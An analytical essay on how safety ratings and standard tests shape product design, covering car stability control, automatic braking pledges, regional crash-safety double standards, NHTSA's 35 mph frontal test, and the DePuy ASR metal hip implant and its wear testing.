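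In Finland, fitment did not rise noticeably faster after 2009, as it should have if the rating rule had a large effect on the whole market. Luoma and Peltola (2016), in *Ajonvakautusjärjestelmän yleistyminen Suomessa*, found that the share of new cars with standard stability control rose at a fairly steady rate from 1998 until every new car had it. Their data covered models that made up 75 percent of the country's cars, but they are rough, since importers supplied dates for only some makes and the researchers filled the gaps from brochures, websites and Euro NCAP. Even a clear acceleration would have been hard to attribute to the rating rule, because the European Parliament voted for the law a month after the rule took effect.

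### The part of stability control that nobody could test

When Euro NCAP began publishing results on how well stability control worked, all 40-plus cars from 2009 passed, according to What Car?'s *Euro NCAP to test stability control*. So there is little sign that this test shaped the feature's details.

A regulator can add a requirement for a property its test would otherwise miss, as NHTSA did in the American stability control rule. In NHTSA's test, a car coasts at 50 mph while a machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other. One second after the wheel is straight again, the car must be rotating at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20 percent. A car that barely responded to the steering could easily meet these limits, so NHTSA also set a minimum for how far the car must move sideways.

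This test covers spinning out but not the opposite failure, in which the front wheels slide and the car runs wide. NHTSA had no practical, repeatable test for that and expected developing one to take several years, so it required the equipment needed to correct the problem and made manufacturers explain on request when their systems would intervene. It thought manufacturers were "highly unlikely" to weaken this function just because it was untested, since every existing system already had the necessary parts. In the multitask model's terms, NHTSA expected the two functions to share most of their cost, making *k* negative.

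Roll stability control, a related system that acts when a vehicle begins to tip, comes closest to being an invention caused by a rating. NHTSA added rollover resistance to its ratings in 2001 and lists the system's introduction among makers' responses. Makers also built SUVs with wheels farther apart. But NHTSA was describing the success of its own programme, and it gives no evidence that engineers began work on the system because of the rating.

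Stability control may also have saved fewer lives than its supporters expected. A later NHTSA analysis linked it to 23 percent fewer fatal crashes for passenger cars and 20 percent fewer for light trucks and vans. *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) argues that such estimates are too high, partly because safer drivers may have bought the system first and some drivers may take more risks with it.

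### Automatic braking and a pledge in place of a law

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver, then brakes if the driver reacts too little. It was on sale before IIHS began rating it in 2013, and Euro NCAP followed in 2014, according to *Effects of nine typical technologies for primary autonomous vehicles on road safety*. Early field evidence came from American crash data for 2010 to 2014, in which models with low-speed automatic braking had 43 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than the same models without it, as *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) System Impact on Fatality and Injury Reduction* reports.

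In March 2016, 20 carmakers made a formal commitment to IIHS and NHTSA, following a promise by ten of them the year before. They would fit automatic braking to at least 95 percent of their light vehicles in the production year beginning September 2022 and include heavier pickups and vans three years later. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make the feature standard three years sooner than regulation could, according to IIHS (2016).

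| Date | Event | Makers at the 95% target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2014 | IIHS and Euro NCAP begin rating automatic braking | – |
| March 2016 | 20 makers sign the US pledge | – |
| August 2019 | End of production year | 4 |
| August 2020 | End of production year | 10 |
| August 2022 | End of production year | 15 |
| August 2023 | Deadline for light vehicles | 20 |
| August 2026 | Deadline including heavier vehicles | 20 |
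| September 2029 | US legal deadline, which NHTSA wants to move to 2031 | – |

The best evidence that the pledge mattered comes from the slowest companies. In 2020, seven years after IIHS began its ratings, five of the 20 makers still fitted automatic braking to fewer than half of their vehicles, according to Safe Home Alabama's *10 Automakers Fulfill Automatic Emergency Braking Pledge Ahead of Schedule*. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche fitted it to 70 to 75 percent of their vehicles in 2022. In the deadline year, each rose by 24 to 26 points, to between 96 and 99 percent, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Cheaper sensors can hardly explain four such similar jumps in the same year. A public pledge with a deadline and yearly progress reports got these makers to fit automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles,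 which the ratings had not done.

But the pledge depended on the ratings for a measurable definition of automatic braking. It used the level that earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's original test. A system qualifies if it slows the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A system could therefore qualify even if the car approached at 25 mph and hit the target at 15 mph.

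The target was also an average across each maker's vehicles, which let companies leave out their heaviest ones. By 2023, General Motors had met the 2026 target even though only 6 percent of its vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds had automatic braking. IIHS president David Harkey considers these vehicles especially important to equip because of the danger they pose to other road users. Stellantis, the last company to meet the target, fitted the system to all of its heavier vehicles in the final year, as did Mercedes-Benz and Nissan, although the pledge did not require it, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

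The rule NHTSA eventually wrote is much more demanding. It requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. In November 2026 the agency proposed a two-year delay. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models in preliminary tests had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

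IIHS views the technology more favourably. It says many current systems far exceed the level in the pledge, partly because it added a pedestrian test in 2019, later extended that test to darkness, and in 2024 introduced a harder test with motorcycle and semitrailer targets. Both accounts can be true, since NHTSA's rule is more demanding. Weak results at high speed might mean makers tuned their systems to the speeds IIHS tests, but stopping from a high speed is also harder.

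The pledge brought basic automatic braking to cars at least six years before any law will require it. It may also have reduced the pressure for an earlier law, although nobody knows how soon NHTSA would otherwise have acted.

### One maker, two markets

A more direct comparison is between similar cars that one maker sells in two markets. Latin NCAP began in 2010 with a moderate overlap crash test like those of IIHS and Euro NCAP. Its tests, and later ones with Global NCAP, the London-based body that supports new rating programmes, showed wide differences between such cars. Some pairs are versions of one model, while others are different models that only fill the same place in the maker's range.

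| Better-protected car | Worse-protected car | Same model? | Reported difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nissan Micra, Europe | Nissan March, Brazil | Look identical, different names | March has a weaker structure and no side airbags or stability control |
| Peugeot 208, made in France | Peugeot 208, made in Brazil | Yes | Brazilian car lacks side reinforcement |
| Kia Picanto, Europe | Kia Picanto, Latin America | Yes | Basic Latin American car has no airbags |
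| Hyundai Accent, US | Hyundai Grand i10, Mexico | No, cheapest sedan in each market | Six airbags and stability control against two airbags |
| Peugeot Rifter, Chile | Peugeot Partner Patagónica, Argentina | No, newer and older designs | Six airbags against two, and an unstable structure in the older car |

The most useful comparison is between the Nissan Micra, which earned four stars from Euro NCAP, and the March, which earned two from Latin NCAP, according to IIHS's *Safety gains aren't global* (2013). The two programmes award stars by different rules, so the structural difference is more informative. The March's structure performed worse in the same type of crash, and the dummy's legs were poorly protected. Nissan clearly knew how to build the stronger car. But Europe had stricter laws, richer buyers and a rating programme 13 years older, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

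The Hyundai and Peugeot van comparisons are weaker because the testers crashed the two vehicles into each other, and a heavier vehicle has an advantage in such a crash whatever its design. But they do show that a rating programme is not enough. When the Grand i10 failed in 2022, Latin NCAP had been testing cars for 12 years. The programme's chairman, Stephan Brodziak, blamed the lack of a compulsory safety label on new cars, without which many buyers never see the results. The FIA Foundation's *Global NCAP car-to-car test demonstrates global vehicle safety double standard* reports that David Ward of the Towards Zero Foundation blamed the Mexican carmakers' association for lobbying to delay legal minimum standards.

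Peugeot sold the Rifter and the Partner Patagónica in neighbouring countries covered by the same rating programme, and both cars complied with local law, according to Global NCAP's *Latest Car to Car Crash test demonstrates ‘zero star’ double standard*. Ratings therefore can't explain why Peugeot offered the older design in one country and the newer one in the other. Local production and price are more likely reasons, since Peugeot built the Partner in Argentina from a 1990s design and imported the Rifter from Europe.

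### The Peugeot 208 and its missing side reinforcement

The Peugeot 208 comes closest to the small overlap case, in which makers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested. The motoring site Pistonudos (2016) reports that the Brazilian-made 208 earned four stars for adult protection in 2014, when Latin NCAP gave it only a frontal test. After a side test, Latin NCAP cut the rating to two stars, and the car turned out to lack side reinforcements found in the European version. The French-made 208 had earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2012.

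This sequence fits the rules of the time. By mid-2013, Latin NCAP had added a side test, but only for its highest rating, so a car could still earn four stars on the frontal crash alone. The Brazilian 208 therefore got a good rating despite weak protection in a side crash, which the rating did not cover.

But Peugeot might have left out the reinforcement even if Latin NCAP had never existed. Kia cut costs differently on the Picanto. It built the car in South Korea and appears to have kept the body as strong as in other markets, including the side reinforcement, but sold the basic version without airbags. That version scored zero stars in a frontal crash, the one type of crash Latin NCAP had tested from the start, so Kia evidently wasn't designing it for the test.

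Some makers improved their Latin American cars while Latin NCAP was new. In the programme's third round of tests, six of ten models earned four stars, whereas nearly 40 percent of all the models tested until then had earned one star or none. Ford and Volkswagen also promised to make front airbags standard on some models in every country the programme covers. Argentina and Brazil were about to require front airbags from 2014, which gave both companies a strong reason to act anyway. The promise also covered the other countries, but once a maker has to fit airbags for Brazil and Argentina, selling the same version elsewhere may cost little extra.

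## The US 35 mph frontal test and crashes at other speeds

NHTSA rates frontal protection on a single crash at 35 mph, which is more severe than nearly all real frontal crashes. Critics say carmakers have therefore tuned belts and airbags for a rare event, leaving people in milder crashes less protected. This test leaves out the same kind of crash at lower speeds, whereas the tests in the earlier car cases left out another side of the car, another seat or another kind of crash.

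### From dummy readings to stars

In the 35 mph test, the car hits a rigid barrier across its full width, which is roughly equivalent to a head-on collision with an identical car going the same speed. The crash involves 36 percent more energy than the original 30 mph legal test. The car also rebounds, so its total change in speed is about 39 mph. NHTSA still uses this set-up. *Final Report of New Car Assessment Program Frontal Impact Testing* (Amin, 2025) describes a 35 mph test of a BMW X3. The dummies in the two front seats both represented average men until 2010, when the one in the passenger seat was replaced with a dummy representing a small woman.

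Four readings from each dummy become probabilities of injury. Hoffenson and Papalambros (2011), in *The Impact of Safety Standards and Policies on Optimal Automobile Design*, give the formulas:

P(head) = Φ((ln H − 7.45231) / 0.73998)

P(neck) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.2269 − 1.9688N))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + exp(10.5456 − 1.568D^0.4612))

P(thigh) = 1 / (1 + exp(5.795 − 0.5196F))

*H* is the head injury criterion, which combines how sharply the head decelerates with how long that lasts, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *N* combines the forces and bending in the neck, *D* is chest compression in millimetres, and *F* is the force on the thigh bone in kilonewtons. The first three formulas give the chance of a serious injury or worse, such as a fracture at the base of the skull. The thigh formula also counts moderate injuries. The chance of at least one injury is then:

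P = 1 − (1 − P(head))(1 − P(neck))(1 − P(chest))(1 − P(thigh))

The example below uses head and chest readings close to the averages for recent cars, with made-up but plausible values for the neck and thigh.

| Body region | Reading | Chance of injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head | H = 266 | 0.6% |
| Neck | N = 0.3 | 6.7% |
| Chest | D = 20 mm | 1.3% |
| Thigh | F = 3 kN | 1.4% |
| At least one | – | 9.8% |

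According to Hoffenson and Papalambros, a car earns five stars if the total chance of injury is up to 10 percent and four stars if it is 11 to 20 percent. This car earns five stars. If its belt compressed the chest by 30 millimetres instead of 20, the total would be 12.8 percent and the car would earn four.

### A belt set for one crash

A carmaker can reduce that chest reading by letting the belt's force limiter give way sooner, as long as the airbag still catches the head. Engineers adjust the limiter, the belt's stiffness and the airbag's inflation together until the belt and airbag share the load well in the test crash.

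A simplified calculation shows why the same settings can be wrong at another speed. Suppose a restraint applies a constant force, set so that a 35 mph crash uses all the space in front of the person. Energy rises with the square of speed, so at 25 mph about half the force would be enough. The restraint still applies the full force and stops the person in about half the distance. A healthy 30-year-old may only be bruised, but the unnecessary force may break an 80-year-old's ribs. Real restraints don't apply constant force, and the front of the car absorbs some of the energy, but the trade-off between speeds still exists. A stiff front makes it worse because the cabin then stops more abruptly at lower speeds too.

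In the multitask model, protection at one speed and protection at the other are substitutes when the belt has one fixed force, so *k* is positive. A belt that adjusted its force to the severity of the crash would reduce this conflict, but a carmaker gets no credit for fitting one when the test uses only one speed.

Tuning can also leave a belt too soft. Hoffenson and Papalambros cite a 2007 IIHS study by Brumbelow, Baker and Nolan, who argued that makers had set their force limiters too low to do well in crash tests. If a limiter gives way too early, the driver can hit the steering wheel through the airbag, so the limiters may have increased deaths in some real crashes.

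Tuning a car for the 35 mph test is not cheating, because buyers get the same car that NHTSA crashed, and the result is accurate for that one crash. Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, did cheat in its side-impact certification tests. In 2023 it disclosed that it had altered the door linings in the test cars but not in the cars it sold, so the tests gave false results for the cars people bought.

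### Viano's case against the frontal test

David Viano, a former General Motors research scientist, made the fullest case against the frontal test in a 2024 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. He reanalysed 31 NCAP tests of small and midsize cars. Ten were from around 1980, before carmakers designed for the test, and the other 21 were of cars from five makers over the next four decades.

Viano had supported the test and credits it with large early gains. By about 1990, the driver's head injury criterion was 40 percent lower than in 1980, and the front passenger's was 68 percent lower. By 2020, the firewall moved only 17 millimetres toward the occupants, compared with 235 in 1980. But he found little further improvement in most dummy readings after airbags and advanced belts became common around 2000. He concludes that carmakers have since been tuning restraints to earn stars in the test,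 without meaningful benefit on the road.

Viano analyzed federal crash records from 1994 to 2015. Frontal crashes with a change in speed of 35 to 40 mph, the range that includes the NCAP test, accounted for 0.33 percent of the belted occupants and 8.6 percent of the severe injuries, including deaths. About half of the severe injuries happened in crashes with a change in speed below 26 mph. Viano also compared the risk of serious injury or death across model years, using records through 2020. For belted drivers, the risk was 1.66 percent in vehicles from 1961 to 1989 and 1.39 percent in those from 2010 to 2021, but the difference was not statistically significant. For belted front passengers, the risk went from 1.52 to 1.42 percent.

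If 0.33 percent of people suffer 8.6 percent of the severe injuries, each of them faces about 26 times the average risk. It is reasonable to test a crash that dangerous, so the first pair of figures is a weaker argument against the test than it seems. The figures do show that a programme with only this frontal test does not cover the crashes in which most severe injuries occur.

The flat trend is weak evidence too. The standard errors on the two driver figures are 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a drop in risk of about three-quarters or a rise of about two-fifths. Viano also compared raw risks, so any change in who was driving or how they crashed would affect the result.

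Some of the dummy readings also kept improving. In Viano's own figures, the driver's average chest compression fell from 29.3 millimetres around 2000 to 19.8 around 2020, a statistically significant change. By NHTSA's formula, that cuts the chance of a serious chest injury from 4.3 to 1.3 percent. The head readings also kept falling after 1990. Viano calls that fall statistically insignificant, but he had only about five cars per decade, and the head reading varied by 26 percent when NHTSA crashed nominally identical cars.

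Viano's more serious charge is that newer cars are worse in mild crashes. He compared the 1994–2015 records with an earlier analysis of crashes from 1988 to 1991. The risk of severe injury in the older data was about twice as high as in the newer data above 35 mph, but only about 40 percent as high between 20 and 30 mph. He calculated that the newer cars prevented 9,144 severe injuries at high speeds but added 8,959 at lower speeds.

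This would be crowding out that harmed many people, but the calculation depends heavily on an assumption. Viano had no older figures for crashes below 20 mph, so he assumed that the 40 percent ratio applied there too. About half of the 8,959 extra injuries come from that assumption. The older data also covered only drivers, and he acknowledges that nobody has established what caused the improvement at high speed. Even if the pattern is real, the star ratings may not have caused all of it. IIHS's tests also encouraged stiffer structures, and the same 35 mph crash test was due to become a legal requirement after 2007.

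Viano declared no conflict of interest. According to *Why NHTSA Matters*, The Safety Record's hostile response to an editorial he published in 2025, he is the journal's chief editor and testifies for manufacturers in lawsuits. The editorial called for cutting NHTSA's research budget by 75 percent. Chantal Parenteau, who extracted the crash data for the 2024 analysis, had testified in an earlier case about a collapsed seat that most of the research she and Viano published in the journal was related to litigation. The judge in that case threw out most of Viano's testimony. These facts are reason to check his calculations carefully, but they don't make the calculations wrong.

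In the seat dispute, industry experts argued that a seat strong enough for a severe rear impact would be too stiff for a mild one. IIHS tested this in 2019 and found that seats that held people better in severe crashes did no worse in mild ones. Seats and belts work differently, but the result shows that a plausible trade-off may not exist in the products on sale.

### The best car for each test speed

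Hoffenson and Papalambros avoided relying on messy crash records by calculating what a carmaker would build if it cared only about the test. They varied the mass and front stiffness of a computer model of a 2003 Ford Explorer from 40 to 160 percent of the original in 49 simulated crashes, each of which took 10 to 20 hours to run. They then fed each result into a Ford model of a belted driver, with 49 combinations of belt stiffness and airbag inflation rate. They estimated which of the 2,401 resulting designs had the lowest chance of injury at 35 mph, then repeated the procedure for 30 and 40 mph.

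The researchers then simulated the three winning designs at a range of speeds and weighted the results by how often each speed occurs in police-reported frontal crashes. In those records, 98.8 percent of the crashes are below 35 mph. The overall chance of injury in a reported crash was 4.1 percent for the 30 mph design, 5.5 percent for the 35 mph design and 5.9 percent for the 40 mph design. Lowering the test speed from 35 to 30 mph would prevent about a quarter of the injuries.

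The 30 mph design was safer only below 30 mph. Above that, the 35 mph design did better, and at the highest speeds the 40 mph design was best. The overall figure also counts a bruised lung and a death equally, so it favors the design that does well in frequent, mild crashes. A programme meant mainly to prevent deaths might test at a different speed.

All three designs also reached the model's maximum mass, 3,680 kilograms. The study assumed the average vehicle weighed 1,650 kilograms. A heavier vehicle loses less speed in a collision, so Hoffenson and Papalambros multiplied each crash speed by 2 × 1,650 / (1,650 + 3,680), or 0.62. A 35 mph crash therefore counted as one at about 22 mph. For a car of average weight, it would count as 35 mph, and the advantage of the 30 mph design would probably be smaller.

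The choice of injury measure mattered less. The designs were similar whether the goal was to prevent moderate, serious or life-threatening injuries. Designing to prevent only critical injuries, such as damage to the brain stem, led to a noticeably stiffer front, which prevented slightly more critical injuries but caused a larger increase in the others.

The star bands also gave makers no reason to reduce injury risk further once a vehicle qualified for five stars. When Hoffenson and Papalambros looked for the design with the lowest injury risk at 35 mph, the best one had a 9 percent risk. The lightest design that kept the risk at or below 10 percent weighed 980 kilograms less and had a 10 percent risk. Both would earn five stars. Hoffenson and Papalambros suggest scoring vehicles out of 100 instead.

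The study shows the effect of tuning a modelled car only for the test. Carmakers must also satisfy the law, other rating programmes and their own engineers, so their cars probably fall somewhere between a design optimised for 35 mph and one optimised for all speeds.

### Why good side ratings don't vindicate the frontal test

The strongest evidence that crash ratings predict survival comes from a different test, the IIHS side crash test. Teoh and Lund's 2011 paper, *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, examined crashes from 2000 to 2009. In left-side crashes, drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 64 percent for vehicles rated acceptable and 49 percent for those rated marginal. These figures are adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

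Every vehicle in the study had standard side airbags for the head and torso, so airbags alone can't explain the difference. The vehicle's structural rating predicted deaths better than any other part of the score. The 70 percent estimate is based on 357 driver deaths, 64 of them in vehicles rated poor. Both researchers worked for IIHS. Even so, the estimate is far above the 12 percent that Teoh and Monfort later found for the small overlap test.

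Vehicles with good side ratings also had lower death rates in other types of crashes. Teoh and Lund take this as a sign that stronger cabins help in every crash, which would be spillover. It could equally mean that makers who did well in the side test were building safer cars in general. If so, some of the 70 percent is not due to side protection.

NHTSA's side-crash star ratings also show a benefit. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity* links five stars, compared with four or fewer, to a 65 percent lower probability of severe injury for men in driver-side crashes and a 37 percent lower one for women. But in *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers*, a study of fatal crashes, IIHS side ratings were not associated with whether adults in the rear seat survived a crash on their side of the vehicle, though only 172 of those passengers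 were in rated vehicles.

None of this answers Viano, because carmakers improve their results in the two tests in different ways. To do well in the side test, a carmaker has to keep the door and pillar away from the occupant, which helps at many speeds. Once a car's cabin survives the frontal test, further gains come mostly from adjusting the belt and airbag, whose best settings depend on speed.

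A good rating may not carry over even to a harder version of the same test. In 2021, IIHS ran a tougher version of its side test on 20 small SUVs that all had good ratings in the original. The new barrier weighed 4,200 pounds instead of 3,300 and hit at 37 mph instead of 31. Only the Mazda CX-5 was rated good, while nine vehicles were acceptable, eight marginal and two poor, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021). Makers had evidently left little margin above the speed and weight that IIHS originally tested.

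Direct evidence on the frontal test is mixed. Viano's review cites a 1983 study by Grush and colleagues that found almost the same driver death rate in cars that met the head injury limit in NCAP tests as in cars that exceeded it. It also cites Kahane's 1994 study for NHTSA of 396 head-on crashes, which found that belted drivers had a 15 to 25 percent lower risk of death in cars with good NCAP results. Both studies cover old cars, whose test results differed much more than those of cars today, so they can't show whether another small improvement in a five-star car helps anyone.

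### What carmakers want from NCAP

In *21st Century NCAP Recommendations 2.0*, the carmakers' American association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, calls NHTSA's ratings a valuable, voluntary way to promote new safety technology and accepts that their influence on vehicle design "can be significant". It wants NHTSA to update its long-term plan every three years, keep the ratings consistent with the law, and give makers enough lead time. It also wants makers to report their own results in all areas of the programme, with occasional audits, so that NHTSA can rate more vehicles. Predictable notice would probably reduce crowding out, but self-reporting would give companies more control over the results.

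The association has had some influence on timing. NHTSA (2025) postponed the pedestrian test and other additions by a year, to model year 2027. The delay followed the association's complaint that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). In the first pedestrian results, released in September 2026, 102 models from ten makers met the criteria, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*. The frontal, side and rollover ratings continue for 2027 models.

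PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* reports that in 2026 NHTSA proposed ending its tests of side airbags with occupants out of position, because the results were hard to reproduce and had not correlated with injuries on the road. Viano makes a similar complaint about the frontal test.

The association suggests that NHTSA explore simulation as an alternative to physical testing, but it doesn't ask for a lower frontal test speed or a second, milder crash. Simulation could make it affordable to score a car at several speeds. Euro NCAP's new 35 km/h frontal crash test already gives carmakers that sell in Europe a reason to avoid belts that are too stiff in a mild crash.

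## Hip implants and the wear test that assumed a well-placed cup

In an artificial hip, a ball turns in a cup. Before selling a new design, makers estimate how fast it will wear by running it in a hip simulator, a machine that imitates walking. The standard wear test sets the cup at a normal angle with the ball exactly at its centre, so it is narrow in much the same way as NHTSA's frontal test, which uses a single speed. In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched a metal hip called the ASR, which wore very little in such tests. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

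### Walking in calf serum

In a total hip replacement, the surgeon removes the top of the thigh bone and inserts a stem that carries the ball. In hip resurfacing, the surgeon keeps most of that bone and caps it with metal, so the ball has to be large. In both operations, the surgeon also fits a cup into the pelvis. From the 1970s to the 1990s, most cups had a bearing surface of polyethylene, a plastic. The plastic slowly sheds particles, and the body's reaction to them can destroy nearby bone. Growing awareness of this problem revived interest in metal balls with metal cups, according to Fisher, Al Hajjar and colleagues (2012), in *(v) Simulation and measurement of wear in metal-on-metal bearings in vitro*.

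The standard ISO 14242-1 sets the loads, movements and surroundings for the wear test. *Effect of femoral head size on the wear of metal on metal* (Al-Hajjar, Fisher and colleagues, 2012) describes a typical set-up at the University of Leeds. The machine holds six joints, each in a bath of diluted calf serum that stands in for the body's fluid. The machine bends and twists the joints under a load that peaks twice in every step, at about the weight of 300 kilograms. After each million steps, the engineers weigh the parts on a balance that reads to a hundredth of a milligram, then convert the lost weight into a volume.

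Metal joints did well under these conditions, and large ones did best. Medley (2016), in *Can physical joint simulators be used to anticipate clinical wear problems*, gathered published simulator results from before the ASR's launch, which he dates to about 2004. He described each joint by its effective radius *R*, which depends on the radius of the ball, *b*, and of the cup, *c*:

R = bc / (c − b)

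A larger ball or a tighter fit increases *R*. That should thicken the film of fluid between the surfaces and spread the load. After setting aside five studies whose wear he judged unrealistically high, Medley fitted a line to the rest, with *R* in metres and wear in cubic millimetres a year:

wear = 4.331/R − 0.288

If the cup's radius is 0.05 millimetres larger than the ball's, the line gives 0.8 cubic millimetres of wear a year for a ball 28 millimetres across and almost none for one 54.5 millimetres across.

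The line accounts for 73 percent of the variation in wear under ideal conditions. When Medley added metal joints that surgeons had removed from patients, a new line accounted for only 9 percent. That drop is less informative than it looks, because surgeons mostly remove hips that have failed and Medley seems to have converted the simulator results wrongly. He equates a year of use with 2 million steps, so he should have doubled the wear per million steps to get a yearly figure, but he describes halving it.

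Large balls also had advantages unrelated to the simulator results. They are harder to dislocate, they allow more movement, and resurfacing requires them. The wear test removed an obvious objection to large metal hips, but it did not create the demand for them.

### The ASR in Europe, America and the registries

DePuy developed the ASR to compete with the Birmingham Hip Resurfacing, a metal hip that had sold well in Europe since 1997. Isaac, Siebel and colleagues (2006), who included a DePuy engineer and several of the design surgeons, listed the improvements they wanted over existing resurfacing hips, including thinner components to save bone, a cup that was easier to position, and a better bearing surface. The ASR's cup had thin walls and was shallower than a hemisphere. Neither feature was a disadvantage in the standard test, which kept the load well away from the rim.

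European rules did not require DePuy to try the ASR in patients first. In *Out of joint*, an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, Cohen (2011) reports that the company met the European standards, which included guidance on simulator testing. A private body, BSI, approved the product on behalf of governments, and the public could not see the evidence.

Simulator results also helped sell the ASR. DePuy's sales staff showed surgeons pictures of two test baths, with clear fluid around the ASR and dark, metal-stained fluid around the Birmingham hip. Tony Nargol, a surgeon in the north of England, found the pictures "very persuasive" and switched to the ASR. An accompanying journal article showed that the testers had changed the ASR's fluid and photographed the two joints at different times.

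In the United States, the two versions of the ASR took different regulatory routes. The FDA treated the resurfacing version as new and required a clinical trial. After two years, 4.9 percent of the ASR patients in that trial had broken the neck of the thigh bone, whereas experienced surgeons should see this fracture in no more than 1 percent of patients a year. DePuy withdrew its application.

The total hip, the ASR XL, needed no trial because FDA cleared it in August 2005 under section 510(k) of American device law, which requires a maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. DePuy's *510(k) Summary* (2005) names two existing metal hips and a set of adapter sleeves, and bases equivalence on similar design, materials and intended use. It gives no wear results, though the full application may have included some. The older devices had mostly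 relied on still older ones, and *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018) traces the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades.

The first clear warning from field data came from Australia, where a national registry records hip operations and any later revisions (surgery to replace part or all of the implant). By 2007 the registry had found an unusually high revision rate for the ASR. Its director, Stephen Graves, said the registry warned DePuy and Australian regulators 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy stopped selling the ASR in Australia at the end of 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after new figures from Britain.

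| Registry | Version | Years after surgery | ASR revised | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, 2007 report | ASR | 2 | 5.2% | About 2% expected |
| Australia | Resurfacing | 5 | 10.9% | 4% for other resurfacings |
| England and Wales, 2010 | Resurfacing | 5 | 12% | – |
| England and Wales, 2010 | Total hip | 5 | 13% | Less than a quarter of that for all hips |
| Australia, trial evidence | Total hip | 7 | 37.1% | 14% for comparable implants |

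The five-year Australian figures come from *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*, and the seven-year figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Stanford v DePuy International Ltd (No 6)* (2016). Australian surgeons implanted about 5,500 ASRs, counting both versions, in about 5,000 people. DePuy sold about 93,000 worldwide.

DePuy argued in the Australian case that surgeons needed time to learn the technique and that the recall had prompted some of the revisions. The recall may well have raised the seven-year figure, but it can't explain the 2007 report. Graves said surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rates as those who did few.

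### A ball against the rim

The leading explanation for the wear is edge loading, in which the ball presses on the rim of the cup instead of its inner surface. A surgeon may set the cup too steeply, which puts the load near its upper edge. The centres of the ball and cup can also drift apart, for example when the surrounding tissue is slack. The ball then shifts sideways as the leg swings and strikes the rim when the heel lands. A shift of less than half a millimetre is enough, and X-rays can't show it. Metal joints depend on a thin protective layer formed from proteins in the joint fluid, and the high pressure at the rim keeps that layer from forming. *Effect of microseparation on contact mechanics in metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Liu, Williams and Fisher, 2014) used a computer model and found that a shift of just over 0.1 millimetres could concentrate the stress sharply at the rim.

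The Leeds researchers reproduced both faults in simulators. They set some cups at a steep 60 to 65 degrees, and in separate runs they shifted the cup sideways by half a millimetre in each step. The table gives wear in cubic millimetres per million steps. The first two rows come from Al-Hajjar and colleagues and the third from Fisher and colleagues. Both groups tested only a few joints in each condition.

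| Metal joint | Standard position | Steep cup | Half-millimetre shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 mm total hip | 0.99 | 2.65 | 4.62 |
| 36 mm total hip | 0.35 | 0.37 | 5.47 |
| 39 mm resurfacing, shallow cup | Below 1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

In the standard position, the 36 mm joint wore about a third as much as the 28 mm joint. With the shift, the two sizes' wear rates did not differ significantly. An engineer choosing a size by the standard test would therefore have picked the larger ball for an advantage that disappeared once the ball hit the rim.

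The shallow cup did worst. Tilting the deeper 36 mm cup to 65 degrees barely changed its wear, because the ball still didn't reach the rim, but the shallow cup wore more than 20 times faster at a similar angle. Medley's references indicate that this joint was an ASR. Fisher and colleagues say the shift raised its wear more than 50 times, but Al-Hajjar and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment as a 14-fold increase, so the exact multiple is doubtful. Fisher and one co-author were paid consultants to DePuy, so they had no obvious reason to make the shallow cup look bad.

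Wear in patients could be far higher still, reaching 96 cubic millimetres a year among failed ASR resurfacing joints. Al-Hajjar and colleagues also cite a study of 240 removed metal hips, which found signs of edge loading in 67 percent of the resurfacing joints and 57 percent of the total hips. Edge loading was evidently not rare, though removed hips can't show how common it is in hips that work well.

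Surgeons' mistakes do not fully explain the failures. Fernández-Valencia, Gallart and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement*, followed 83 ASR cups for an average of 2.9 years. All were at a correct angle, yet eight hips needed revision. An invisible sideways shift could account for this, but the researchers found no correlation between metal levels in the blood and failure, so wear may not have been the whole problem. The total hips could also corrode at the joint between the large ball and the stem, which the simulator studies did not examine.

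### A standard for badly placed cups

In May 2018, fifteen years after the ASR's launch, ISO published ISO 14242-4, a test for edge loading. The test covers both steep cups and separation during movement (ISO, 2018). ISO confirmed the standard after a review in 2023.

Regulators have reasons to look for such results, but it is unclear how firmly they expect them. MeDe Innovation, a British research centre, says in *Improved hip testing standard will better predict risk of failure* that tests against the most current ISO standard provide the evidence of performance for European approval, and that American practice is similar. ASTM (2023), an American standards body, cites ISO 14242-4 in its guide to hip wear testing. None of this obliges a maker to run the test, since consensus standards are voluntary.

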